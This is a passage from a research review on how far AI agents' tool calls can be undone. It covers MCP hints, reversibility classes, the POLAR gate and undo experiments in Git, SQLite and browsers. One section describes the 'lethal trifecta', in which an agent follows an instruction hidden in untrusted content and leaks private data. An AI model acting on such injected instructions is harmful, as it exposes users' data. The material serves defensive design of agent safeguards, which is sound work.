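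It also has no model of the effects. The definition of `delete_file` specifies that the tool needs a path, but not what happens to links that point to the file or whether deleting the last file in a folder also deletes the folder. The provider can also change the software behind the tool at any time. *POLAR* (2026), a system for preventing risky tool calls, partly avoids this problem by searching through declared inverses.

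The baseline, meaning what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, is even harder to compute. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to find it. In a shared folder, finding it would require predicting what everyone else using the folder was about to do.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) tries to close these gaps while tracking only a small part of the state. An engineer picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory, and the software uses logs to count how often each type of call led from one combination of facts to another. Because the counts are only a sample, the software assumes the worst probabilities consistent with them. It then calculates the highest chance that any agent, however badly it behaves, could reach an unsafe state within a set number of steps. If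 that chance is too high, the software blocks types of call one at a time until it is low enough. The agent is always allowed to stop and hand over to a person.

In tests with seven agents, six of them built on language models, this filter allowed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. It also worked in a file-system test that contained a danger missing from the logs. A simpler method, which treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, certified that system as safe and failed.

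Reachability calculations can work for agents that use tools, at least where an engineer knows the system and has plenty of logs. The engineer has to choose facts that capture everything relevant and list every result each type of call might have, because the guarantee fails if any result is left out.

The method also needs many recorded calls, and a user who has just connected an unfamiliar server has none from it. Suppose an engineer wants 95% confidence about a call with two possible results, in a system with 50 combinations of facts and call types. By Baheri and Wei's formula, after 100 recorded calls the software must allow for the bad result being about 20 percentage points more likely than its frequency in the logs. Reducing this margin to about 2 points takes 10,000 calls.

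Even with perfect logs, the method would not identify which calls are irreversible. Baheri and Wei give "an irreversible call has executed" as an example of a fact, but the software can track it only if someone has already decided which calls are irreversible.

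## The view that tools should declare how to undo their effects

Computing whether an action can be undone requires a description of what the action does, and the tool's provider is often the best person to write it. An office that runs a file server knows whether deleted files go to a trash folder, how long they stay there and who may restore them. Some researchers therefore keep MCP's idea of having the provider describe each tool in advance, but think that four true-or-false labels are the wrong description. They want a recovery declaration, a machine-readable statement of how to undo a tool's effect, who can do it and under what conditions.

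If `delete_file` moved files to a trash folder, its declaration might look like this, in a format made up for the example:

```json
{
  "tool": "delete_file",
  "undoWith": "restore_file",
  "whoCanUndo": "anyone who may delete the file",
  "availableFor": "30 days",
  "failsIf": "another file now has the same path"
}
```

Database engineers have long used a similar technique called a saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. Programmers split a long job into steps and pair each step with another that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. This is manageable when one team writes both the steps and the compensations, but an agent combines tools written by other people. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov observe that each agent system now keeps a private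 record of which calls have inverses, because the shared interface doesn't carry that information.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) give a more theoretical reason for changing the tools. They study users who change their minds while an agent is working. Once the agent has booked a ticket with a cancellation fee, even a perfect planner cannot avoid the fee if the user picks another date. This follows from the definition of a compensable action, so it adds little to what we know about agents, but it shows where effort would help. A provider can add a way to compensate for an action, or let the agent postpone the irreversible step.

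In their experiments, an agent used such information to adapt when the user changed a requirement. It found its earliest action that conflicted with the change, undid or compensated for its work from that point on, and made a new plan. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, this gave results about as good as starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. The researchers had labelled the simulated tools themselves, so the experiments show that correct declarations are useful but not how to obtain them.

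### Reversibility Classes

In *Can You Undo It?*, published in November 2026, Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi propose a scheme called Reversibility Classes, which puts every call on a scale from R0 to R4:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify the user |
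| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without a person's authorisation |

R3 also includes any change to access rights, passwords or service availability. The classes describe only recovery. A compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so a host needs separate checks on how severe a mistake would be and whether the user authorised the action.

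Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
2. The agent can already write that state back with its own permissions and without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

If only a technician can reverse a deletion on the office server, the deletion fails the second condition and belongs in R3. A change to a price list on the company's public website fails the third condition as soon as a customer reads the new version, even if the agent can restore the old one immediately.

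The third condition also makes deliberately delivering content to outsiders R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Emailing a customer with `send_report` is therefore R4, including when the only mistake is a wrong total that a second email could correct. Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, use an email followed by a correction as an example of a compensable action. A host that combined declarations from both schemes would apply incompatible standards to sending messages, one of the most common things an agent does.

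Unlike a hint, a class can depend on the call's arguments. Each tool has a base class that reflects the broadest effect it can have, and a list of rules can assign a different class to particular arguments. The software applies the first rule that matches and otherwise keeps the base class. For example, if a file-editing tool can preview an edit without saving it, a rule can put previews in R0 while real edits stay in a higher class. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that any rule that lowers a class should match a specific safe form of the call, rather than only check that no dangerous keyword appears. A database query that begins with SELECT looks like a read, but it can call a function that changes data.

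In 738 checks with sample inputs, the software assigned the expected class every time. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the rules the software uses, so the result shows only that it follows them. Like MCP's defaults, the scheme treats unknown tools as the worst case, so a tool missing from its register starts in R4.

A host can also earn a lower class by saving the earlier state first. Suppose `delete_file` removes files permanently and is in R4. Whoever runs the host can declare what it will save before each deletion, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. A deletion then goes as follows:

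1. The host copies the file and receives a reference to the copy.
2. The classifier checks the declaration and the confirmation that the copy exists.
3. It rates this deletion R1 and records the reference in the audit log.
4. The host deletes the file.

If the copy fails, the deletion stays in R4. A saved file cannot lower the class of a payment, a change to access rights or a disclosure. The classifier neither makes the copy nor checks that restoring it is safe, which matters because some undo procedures in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments lost information or erased other people's later work.

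They have also drafted classes for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 of these in R0. Of the 203 tools that can change something, 49 are in R1 or R2, 39 are in R3 and 115 are in R4. According to these drafts, an agent working alone could undo or compensate for the effects of only about a quarter of those 203 tools. The share of calls it could undo may be higher, because a base class describes the broadest thing a tool can do.

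### POLAR

Someone who puts a tool in one of these classes has to judge directly how recoverable its effects are. The system in *POLAR*, which Yunju Kang, Seonghyeon Cho and colleagues published in October 2026, instead derives this from declared relations between tools. A person called the curator declares one or more of five relations for every tool that changes something, and attaches to each a confidence above 0 and at most 1. With examples from an office, the relations are:

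| Declared relation | Example | Score for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | `delete_file` undoes `create_file` | The confidence |
| Undo under a condition | The agent can restore a file for 30 days | The confidence if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | A refund minus a fee | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible use | Purging a file from the trash | 0 |
| External side effect | Emailing a report to a customer | 0 |

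When an agent proposes a call that would change something, POLAR does the following:

1. It reconstructs the current state from the database and the calls the agent has made. It does not use the model's own account of what happened.
2. It looks for a declared way to undo the proposed call and checks any condition against the current state. It ignores relations that are in dispute, and those that a language model has drafted but no person has approved.
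3. It combines the steps it finds into a possible route back, or reports the first step that has none.
4. It scores the route by its weakest step.
5. If it has found no complete route, or the score is below 0.80, it refuses the call.

In symbols, the score of a route $\pi$ made up of steps $u$ is

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

Suppose undoing a booking takes two steps. The first releases the seat and scores 0.99. The second is a refund with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, which scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The route scores 0.81, and POLAR allows the booking. If the loss were 0.2, the refund would score 0.72 and POLAR would refuse the booking.

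This score is not the probability that the agent can undo the call. A route of ten steps that each score 0.9 also scores 0.9 overall, but if each step had an independent 90% chance of working, the whole route would work only about 35% of the time. POLAR also never tries the route, and the tested version does not predict the state after the proposed call. Anyone wanting to use its scores as a prior would first have to compare them with how often recovery succeeds.

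### What happened when POLAR refused calls

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Each model did 150 runs in each domain with POLAR and 150 without. The table shows how POLAR changed the mean reward, the benchmark's score from 0 to 1 for doing the task correctly.

| Domain | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
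|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Adding POLAR raised the mean reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Stronger agents often did worse with it. gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B had the highest scores on the airline and retail tasks without POLAR, and adding it lowered their scores in five of their six combinations.

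POLAR's refusal to let agents return delivered goods plausibly explains the retail losses. The curator had declared that the return tool has an external side effect, so calls to it scored 0 and POLAR blocked them, 150 times with gpt-oss-120B alone. But customers often have good reason to return goods, and an agent that cannot process the return fails the task. A gate whose only response to an irreversible action is to refuse it will also block actions the user wants.

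The airline gains are also hard to attribute to the search for a way to undo changes. In another experiment with one small model, Qwen3-8B, the researchers let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline declarations contain none, so this version refused almost every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The two figures come from separate runs and their margins of error overlap, but they suggest that a weak agent may do better on these tasks simply because something stops it from making changes.

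The choice of threshold also matters, at least in the airline domain. The researchers logged 996 decisions for which POLAR had at least one possible route. In retail, every decision had a route that scored 0.80 or more, but in the airline domain only 36.6% did. A threshold of 0.50 would have admitted all the airline decisions, while one of 0.85 would have admitted only 17.6%.

None of these results measures how much harm POLAR prevented. It blocked 1,745 calls, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless, or recorded whether the customer had authorised them.

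### Eight ways for successful calls to go wrong

Some problems would remain even if every tool declared how to undo its effects. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same moment to save time. Both tools work correctly and both bookings succeed, but the total is over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight.

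In September 2026 Trofimov and Novikov published a catalogue of eight such anomalies, in which the effects left in the world do not match the outcome of the job. For each, they worked out what a tool's interface would have to offer to prevent it, and whether MCP's four hints can express this.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What would prevent it | Can the hints express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended action takes effect twice | A way to recognise a repeated request | In part, through `idempotentHint` |
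| Missing effect | The job finishes although a required action never happened | A reliable report of the outcome, and all-or-nothing execution across tools | No |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent compensates without knowing whether the action happened | A way to learn the outcome first | No |
| Residue | The agent abandons the job but an effect remains | A way to prevent or neutralise the effect | No |
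| Premature effect | An effect goes out before the job's outcome is settled | A preview, or a provisional hold that expires | No |
| Contaminated speculation | A finished job relies on something the agent later cancels | A record of which effects depend on which | No |
| Conflicting effects | Two separate jobs change the same thing and the order matters | Coordination over the shared resource | No |
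| Phantom compensation | The agent withdraws an effect, but an outsider has already reacted to it | Control over who can see the effect, and when | No |

The duplicated effect can happen with any payment. Suppose an agent calls a tool named `pay_invoice` and the payment goes through, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent does not know whether it has paid. If it tries again, it pays the invoice twice. If it assumes the payment worked, it will sometimes be wrong and leave an invoice unpaid. If it requests a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. Abandoning the job can leave an unwanted payment in place, and waiting does not finish the job.

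Knowing that a refund reverses a payment does not help here, and may lead the agent to make the orphaned compensation. The agent needs a way to resolve the uncertainty. If it sends an idempotency key such as "invoice-4417" with each attempt, the payment service can return the result of the first attempt instead of paying again, but `idempotentHint` does not supply one. MCP has since added a feature called tasks, which gives the agent a reference for checking whether a long operation has finished. This helps with part of the problem, but the connection can fail before the reference arrives.

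In the phantom compensation, the undo works, but an outsider has already acted on the original change. Suppose a company's agent offers to buy 500 chairs from a supplier. The supplier reads the offer and orders timber. The company then withdraws the offer, and its records look as they did before. But the timber is still on its way, and none of the agent's tools can cancel the timber order. A tool can only control when the supplier sees the offer, for instance by holding it until a manager has approved it. This is also why R1 requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

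Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the hints cannot fully express any of the eight capabilities. This finding concerns the protocol's vocabulary, and individual tools may do better. For example, a provider can add an input for an idempotency key and explain it in the tool's description, but every host then needs separate support for that tool. The catalogue may also be incomplete, since they have not proved that it covers every way to lose control of an effect. None of the six agent systems they examined prevents all eight anomalies, and none can control how outsiders react.

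### Proposals to extend MCP

The current Model Context Protocol specification has no field for a recovery declaration. Its guidance on tools that keep data between calls suggests putting such information in the tool's description, and gives the example of shopping baskets that expire after 24 hours of inactivity. A model can read that description, but a host cannot easily apply a rule to it.

Contributors have suggested several additions. Most take the form of a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), the formal route for changing the protocol.

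| Proposal | What it would add | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| `reversibleHint` | A label for whether the tool's effects can be undone | Discussion thread, March 2026 |
| SEP-1862 | Labels for one particular call, on request | Draft |
| SEP-1913 | Labels for trust and sensitivity, on results as well as tools | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | A broader set of tool labels for governance and user interfaces | Draft |

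Only `reversibleHint` is aimed directly at reversibility. As Dumbris describes it, the hint would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently, since both actions can count as destructive. But it would be another true-or-false label, so it would not specify which tool restores the file, how long the file stays recoverable or who may restore it.

*SEP-1862*, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), would let a tool's labels depend on the call. Its example is a tool called `manage_files`, which can both read and delete. The tool's fixed labels have to mark it as destructive, so a host asks for approval even for a read. Under the proposal, the host could send the server the intended arguments before making the call, and the server would return the tool's definition with labels for that case, such as `readOnlyHint: true` for a read. The fixed labels would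 remain as a fallback and describe the worst case.

The argument rules in Reversibility Classes serve the same purpose, but a host can inspect those rules in advance. A server that answers separately for each call could account for facts the arguments do not reveal, such as whether a backup exists. It could also give a false answer for one harmful call and accurate answers for all the others, which would be hard to detect. Connor Peet of Microsoft, who likes the proposal, asked what a host should do if the server's reply changes the inputs the tool accepts, since the model has already chosen its inputs by then.

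SEP-1913 addresses information leaks. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after running into gaps while using MCP in their products. Under the proposal, a session's sensitivity label could rise but never fall once the session has handled sensitive data. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, posting as kapil8811, has written trial code (*added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*) that lets a server declare how sensitive its data is, where the data goes and how severe the outcome of a call could be. Such labels could help a host prevent irreversible disclosures, but they would not describe how to undo anything.

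The interest group's charter, which Model Context Protocol published in April 2026, lists all three SEPs as drafts, meaning that each has a sponsor but has not yet entered formal review by the core maintainers. At the end of November 2026, none of the three was in the project's index of accepted and final proposals. SEP-1862 took over two months to find a sponsor, who was later inactive for 18 days, according to an automated project reminder.

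### The cost of writing declarations and checking them

Good declarations take work to write and to update whenever a provider changes a tool. POLAR needs a curator for every new set of tools, and Kang and colleagues did not measure how much effort this took. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their 536 ratings with help from AI. Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 tools on the public servers they could reach, more than 180 times the number Waghmare and Sufi rated.

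People who know a scheme well can still disagree about how to apply it. Sufi reviewed 150 of the draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and settled on a class for 148 tools. His class matched the register's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. Some of the differences came from unclear definitions, such as whether to count outsiders who might have noticed a change. These results can't establish an error rate, because the sample included every tool in R1 and R2 and the only reviewer was a co-author. But the scheme needs clearer definitions before thousands of providers could apply it consistently.

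The work would be more manageable if each provider described its own tools once and every host used those descriptions. But an unknown provider can write a false recovery declaration as easily as a false hint, for example by promising a `restore_file` tool that does nothing. Honest omissions are dangerous too. If POLAR's curator declares a tool's inverse but forgets that the tool also emails the customer, POLAR may approve a call it should refuse.

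Recovery declarations are much easier to test than hints. Harmless calls cannot disprove a warning such as `destructiveHint: true`, however many a host makes. But a host can test whether `restore_file` undoes `delete_file` by deleting a test file, restoring it and comparing the two versions. Waghmare and Sufi argue that declarations should be falsifiable in this way, and their tests revealed a missing condition in one of their R1 ratings. Such tests can catch careless or outdated declarations, but they offer less protection against a malicious server, which could restore test files and destroy real ones.

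It is also unclear what a host would do with the extra detail, an objection Jonathan Hefner raised to an early draft of SEP-1984. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested requires approval for R2, R3 and R4 alike, and leaves R0 and R1 to the host's usual settings. POLAR converts its score to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.80. If a true-or-false label gave the same verdicts, the result for the agent would be the same.

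The detail becomes useful when a host can do more than ask the user for approval or refuse the action. For example, the host might save a copy before a deletion, run the declared undo when the user notices a mistake, or let an agent spend up to €50 on cancellation fees. Providers could try this now by putting recovery declarations in the `_meta` field of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which recommends using the field to gather evidence before proposing a new annotation.

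## Whether one label per tool can track a property that depends on the situation

Suppose an agent calls `write_file`, a tool on MCP's reference file server, with the path `notes.txt`. If the folder has no file of that name, the tool creates one. If one already exists, the tool overwrites it and may destroy the only copy of someone's notes. The two calls can be identical. According to the server's documentation, which LLLeoLi republishes, the tool has `destructiveHint: true`, and that value applies in both cases.

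A label depends only on the tool, but reversibility depends on at least four things:

$$r(t, a, s, p)$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $a$ the arguments, $s$ the state of the environment at the time of the call, and $p$ the principal. *Can You Undo It?* uses "principal" for the actor whose permissions and means of recovery count. Let $r$ be 1 if the principal can undo the call and 0 if not. A fixed label $L(t)$ can match $r$ for every call only if $r$ never changes with $a$, $s$ or $p$. A tool that returns the current time meets this condition because there is never anything to undo. So does a tool whose effect can be reversed for all arguments and states, if everyone who may use the tool may also carry out the steps that undo it.

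Most tools that change something don't meet the condition, so whoever labels them has to describe either the worst case or the typical one. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to such a tool and could undo 80 of them, and the host asks for approval whenever it expects a call to be permanent:

| What the host relies on | Unnecessary prompts | Permanent calls without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A worst-case label ("cannot be undone") | 80 | 0 |
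| A typical-case label ("can be undone") | 0 | 20 |
| An accurate answer for each call | 0 | 0 |

MCP favours the worst case, since `destructiveHint: true` means only that some call may destroy something. This works tolerably well for destruction, because many tools cannot destroy anything whatever their arguments. But almost any change can become permanent in some situation, so a worst-case label would work badly for reversibility. For example, a newly created file is hard to take back once a colleague has read it and acted on it. A strict worst-case label would mark nearly every tool that changes anything as irreversible, which would add little to what a host can already learn from `readOnlyHint`.

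A typical-case label is more informative, but typical use differs between users. One office may use `delete_file` on temporary exports that anyone can produce again, and another may use it on signed contracts. The provider sends both the same label. Even `openWorldHint` has this problem. According to Model Context Protocol's March 2026 blog post, "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs.

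Some researchers use fixed ratings anyway. Zhai and colleagues give each action one reversibility class and use these classes to calculate a "reversibility ratio" for a whole task. The ratio depends on the task's tools and is known before the agent starts. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) rates tools from 1 to 5, with reversibility as one of three criteria, and its annotators see only each tool's name and description. A fixed rating is the only kind available when software is choosing which tools to offer a model, or when a planner is comparing two ways of doing a job, because the call's arguments and the state it will run in don't exist yet.

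Once the model has proposed a particular call, that reason no longer applies. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, starts from the observation that the same request can be reasonable in one situation and unsafe in another, depending partly on whom the action affects and whether anyone can still intervene. *STARS* (2026), which studies the risk of invoking an agent's skills, concludes that screening in advance is necessary because it establishes what a skill can do, but that it is not enough when the danger depends on the request and on what the agent has already done.

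### Five ways an accurate hint can mislead

In each of these cases the hint is correct under MCP's definitions, but a host that used it to guess whether the agent can undo the call could guess wrongly:

| Tool | Accurate hint | Why it is a poor guide to undoing |
|---|---|---|
| `run_sql`, which runs any database command | `destructiveHint: true` | Many commands only count or list rows |
| `send_message` | `destructiveHint: false` | The sender cannot make the recipient forget the message |
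| `delete_file` | `idempotentHint: true` | A second call does no harm, but the first may remove the only copy |
| `fetch_page`, which reads a web page | `readOnlyHint: true` | The request itself can disclose private information |
| `trash_file` | `destructiveHint: true` | The agent can restore the file until the trash is emptied |

The problem with `run_sql` is worst for tools that do many jobs. A tool that runs shell commands can list a folder or erase a disk. Appwrite (2026), whose software provides databases and other services for app developers, had to label a gateway tool that passes calls on to many operations. Its developers used the operations' names to sort them into reads, writes, deletions and unknowns, but gave the gateway its own conservative set of labels. According to an automated review of the change, the gateway is no longer labelled non-destructive. The new label is safe,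 but it also applies when the agent only uses the gateway to look something up.

A single optional argument can cause the same problem in smaller tools. The reference file server's `edit_file` has a `dryRun` option that shows what an edit would do without saving it, but the tool is marked destructive even for previews. An option can also add an effect to a tool that looks harmless. When Sufi reviewed the draft ratings in the Reversibility Classes register, an AI assistant suggested that `browser_find`, which searches a web page, has no effect. The assistant had missed an option that writes the results to a file.

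Additive actions can also become harder to undo as other actions build on them. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that provisionally reserves a room, sends invitations naming the room, and then cancels the reservation. The cancellation succeeds, but the guests have the wrong room. Before the invitations went out, the agent could easily have cancelled the reservation without consequences.

Idempotence and reversibility are separate properties. Setting a price to €10 is idempotent but erases the old price, while adding one to a counter is not idempotent but can be undone by subtracting one. `idempotentHint` alone is therefore no logical basis for guessing whether an action can be undone. Trofimov and Novikov point out more generally that such properties do not fit on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. The word "idempotent" can also cause confusion, because Zhai and colleagues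 apply it to an action only if it leaves the outside world unchanged, which excludes deletion.

Calling `fetch_page` doesn't change the agent's own files, so there is nothing to restore. But the site's operator can record every web address that visitors request. If the agent puts a customer's name in the address, the operator may have that name permanently.

### Undo procedures that work only in some situations

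Waghmare and Sufi used real software to test how much the situation matters. They ran six unmodified MCP tools for Git, which keeps the history of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database. They tested 16 scenarios, each with two text samples, one in basic ASCII characters and one with Unicode characters. Repeating the full set gave the same outcomes. They chose the scenarios to test particular claims about recovery, so the counts don't measure how often recovery fails in ordinary use, though a single failure disproves a claim that an undo always works.

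Git stores a project's history as a chain of commits, and `git_commit` adds one to the end. Waghmare and Sufi's register rates the tool R1, or exactly restorable, because a command called a soft reset can move the project back by one commit without touching the files. The results depended on the circumstances:

- After an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored everything they measured, with both samples.
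- If the commit completed a merge, which joins two lines of work, the reset restored the files and the position in the history. With both samples, it did not restore the three markers that Git uses to remember an unfinished merge. Anyone who then committed again would record an ordinary change, and the history would no longer show that the two lines had joined.
- If a colleague had added a commit in the meantime, moving back by one removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, again with both samples. The colleague's file remained on disk.

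Dropping a database table is the opposite of creating one, and with a plain table it returned the database to its earlier state in both samples. If the table numbered its rows automatically, dropping it left behind an empty internal table that SQLite had created to keep count, so the restoration was not exact, though the difference is trivial. The failure was more serious when someone added a row to the new table before the agent dropped it. The row was lost in both samples, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

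That last undo was a complete success by a simple definition of reversibility, since the agent returned the database to its earlier state. The problem appears when the result is compared with Krakovna and colleagues' baseline, a world in which the agent did not take the action. This baseline is usually a better comparison than the past for a shared system, because it includes what other people did in the meantime. A new row in a table that exists only because the agent created it is a harder case, since the person who added the row has lost it, but without the agent there would have been no table to put it in.

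Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with text files separate the two tests clearly. An agent edited a file, and in some scenarios a colleague then edited it too. The researchers compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first puts back a copy saved before the edit, the second does so only if nobody has changed the file since, and the third merges the versions to remove only the agent's part. They used four versions of the file (ASCII or Unicode text, each with two styles of line ending), and all four gave the same results:

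| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

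In a fourth scenario, the software could not save a copy beforehand and withheld the edit. That brings the total to 48 observations.

Whether the agent can undo its edit cleanly depends on how the undo interacts with someone else's later change. Database researchers say that two operations commute if their order makes no difference. Edits to different paragraphs normally commute, while edits to the same line normally don't. Trofimov and Novikov note that commutativity is a property of a pair of operations and often also depends on the state. A label on a single tool therefore can't express it.

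Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether closing a browser tab destroys a draft that someone has typed into a form. They tried four kinds of text box, which differed in how the page saved the draft, and a rich-text editor that saved nothing. These are the results of reopening the closed tab from the browser's history:

| How the page keeps the draft | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box, no saving | Full draft | Full draft | Empty |
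| Text box, saved for the session | Full draft | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box, saved locally after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box, saved locally after the first edit only | Full draft | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, no saving | Empty | Empty | Empty |

If the user instead opened the page's address again, all three browsers behaved alike. The box that saved every change came back in full, the one that saved only the first edit came back with that edit, and the others were empty. The researchers ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, including cases for several other routes, and got the same results when they repeated them all. Each entry in the table comes from two drafts. The researchers controlled Safari through its ordinary desktop window and ran the other two browsers without a window, so the difference may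 not be due to the browsers themselves.

An agent calls the same tool every time it closes a tab, but whether a draft in that tab survives depends on how the developer built the web page, which browser the user has and how the user tries to get the tab back. The register gives closing a tab a single class, R3. That is a reasonable middle choice, but it is too cautious for the page that saves every change and may not be cautious enough for the rich-text editor.

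### Tools that share a session

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the other tools the agent can use. If someone using the reference file server also connects a server that can delete directories in the same folder, the agent gains a way to undo `create_directory`, although neither the tool nor its label has changed.

More tools can also create new ways to do permanent harm. Model Context Protocol's post describes a combination that the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta":

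1. The agent can read private data.
2. It also reads content from people the user has no reason to trust, such as web pages or incoming emails.
3. It can send information to the outside world.

An agent with all three abilities may follow an instruction hidden in the untrusted content and send the private data to a stranger. If it lacks any one of them, it cannot leak the data this way.

Users often combine tools from several servers, and whoever labels one server's tools doesn't know which other servers will be connected. Only the host has the full list of tools, and `openWorldHint` is only a crude way to spot dangerous combinations. A web search and an outgoing email can both count as "open world", although the search mainly brings information in and the email sends it out.

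A host can track what has happened in the session instead of relying on a fixed rating for each tool. Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a guard that does this. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any later call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs from two benchmarks, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have required approval before that action in all 29, while a simple rule requiring approval before every write would have done so in 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web requests as a possible way for data to leak. When the researchers treated them as ordinary reads, the guard's total fell to 18.

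Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have prompted the user 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule. These figures come from one model, and from only 29 of the 47 runs in which an attack had succeeded. The researchers analysed recordings, so the figures can't show what users would have approved. But they do illustrate how a call can need approval because of what the agent read earlier, even when a fixed label correctly describes it as read-only.

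### Labels that depend on the call

Supporters of labels can reply that nothing forces a label to stay the same for every call. Proposals already exist for labels that use more information, and each asks more of whoever provides or runs the tools:

| Approach | What the answer can depend on | What somebody must supply |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's hints | The tool | Four true-or-false values |
| Argument rules, as in Reversibility Classes | The tool and the arguments | A list of rules for each tool |
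| Labels on request, as in SEP-1862 | The tool, the arguments and anything else the server checks | Server code that answers before the call |
| *POLAR* | The tool, the arguments and the current state | Declared relations between tools and a record of the state |
| A reachability calculation | All of these and every later action | A model of the whole environment |

The Model Context Protocol already allows a tool's labels to vary somewhat by user and over time. Its current schema lets a server mark its list of tools as private to one user, set a time after which the host should fetch the list again, and notify the host when the list changes. A server could therefore label a deletion tool as less dangerous for an administrator's agent than for an intern's, or change the tool's labels when backups stop running. It could not use these features to label two calls to the same tool differently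 based on their arguments.

Argument rules probably give the most benefit for the effort. A rule that recognises `dryRun: true` is easy to write and check, and it removes unnecessary prompts for dry runs. Rules for `run_sql` are much harder because the argument is itself a small program. Argument rules can't help with `write_file`, because whether a call can be undone depends on whether the file already exists.

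A server that answers on request could check whether the file exists. SEP-1862, Morrow's proposal for such requests, describes a related problem at GitHub, where a tool that can read both public and private code has to request access to private code even when the user wants only public code. An answer for the particular call would solve both problems. But under the proposal, servers should reply within milliseconds, which is enough time to look up whether a path exists but often too little to search for a sequence of actions that would undo the call. The server also has no information about the agent's other tools or what the agent has already read. The charter of the Model Context Protocol's interest group still leaves open whether the protocol should have labels that change between calls.

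Software can also compute a label without making it depend on the situation. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, each tool has a list of the kinds of effect it may have, and each kind has a limit on how far the system can undo it. The weakest of these limits determines the tool's rating. The tool's author can declare it harder to undo than the computed rating, but the system won't start if any tool is declared easier to undo. This is a good defence against overoptimistic labels, but each tool still has only one rating, so the same problem remains for tools that do many jobs.

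The more information a label uses, the closer declaring reversibility comes to computing it. A server that checks whether a file exists, whether a backup is recent and whether this user may restore it does a small part of the calculation that Krakovna and colleagues described. A provider has to decide how many such checks are worth making. For many tools, one or two would settle most cases. A deletion tool, for example, might need to check only whether the folder has a working trash.

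No check made before a call can settle every case, though, because whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on what happens afterwards. When the agent edited the shared file, nobody could have known whether a colleague would change the same line an hour later. Waghmare and Sufi therefore also tested safeguards that run at the time of the undo. For example, before moving a Git project back by one commit, a safeguard checks that the latest commit is still the agent's own. In both samples where a colleague had committed since, the safeguard left the history alone, so the colleague's commit survived.

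## How much a hint should change the estimate that a call can be undone

Even when a host cannot determine before a call whether the agent will be able to undo it, the host can estimate the odds. A hint might improve that estimate, but only if the tool has one and it matches what the tool does.

### How many tools carry hints

Three counts from 2026 give very different results. The largest is the census in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. On 27 July, Trofimov and Novikov copied MCP's official registry, a public list of servers, and requested a tool list from each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address, without calling any of the tools. About half of the servers responded, and most of the others failed to connect. Those that responded listed 98,291 tools, of which 74.0% had at least one hint.

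One publisher, registered as pipeworx-io, supplied 44,227 of those tools (45.0%), all with all four hints. Without this publisher, the share of tools with at least one hint falls to 52.8%.

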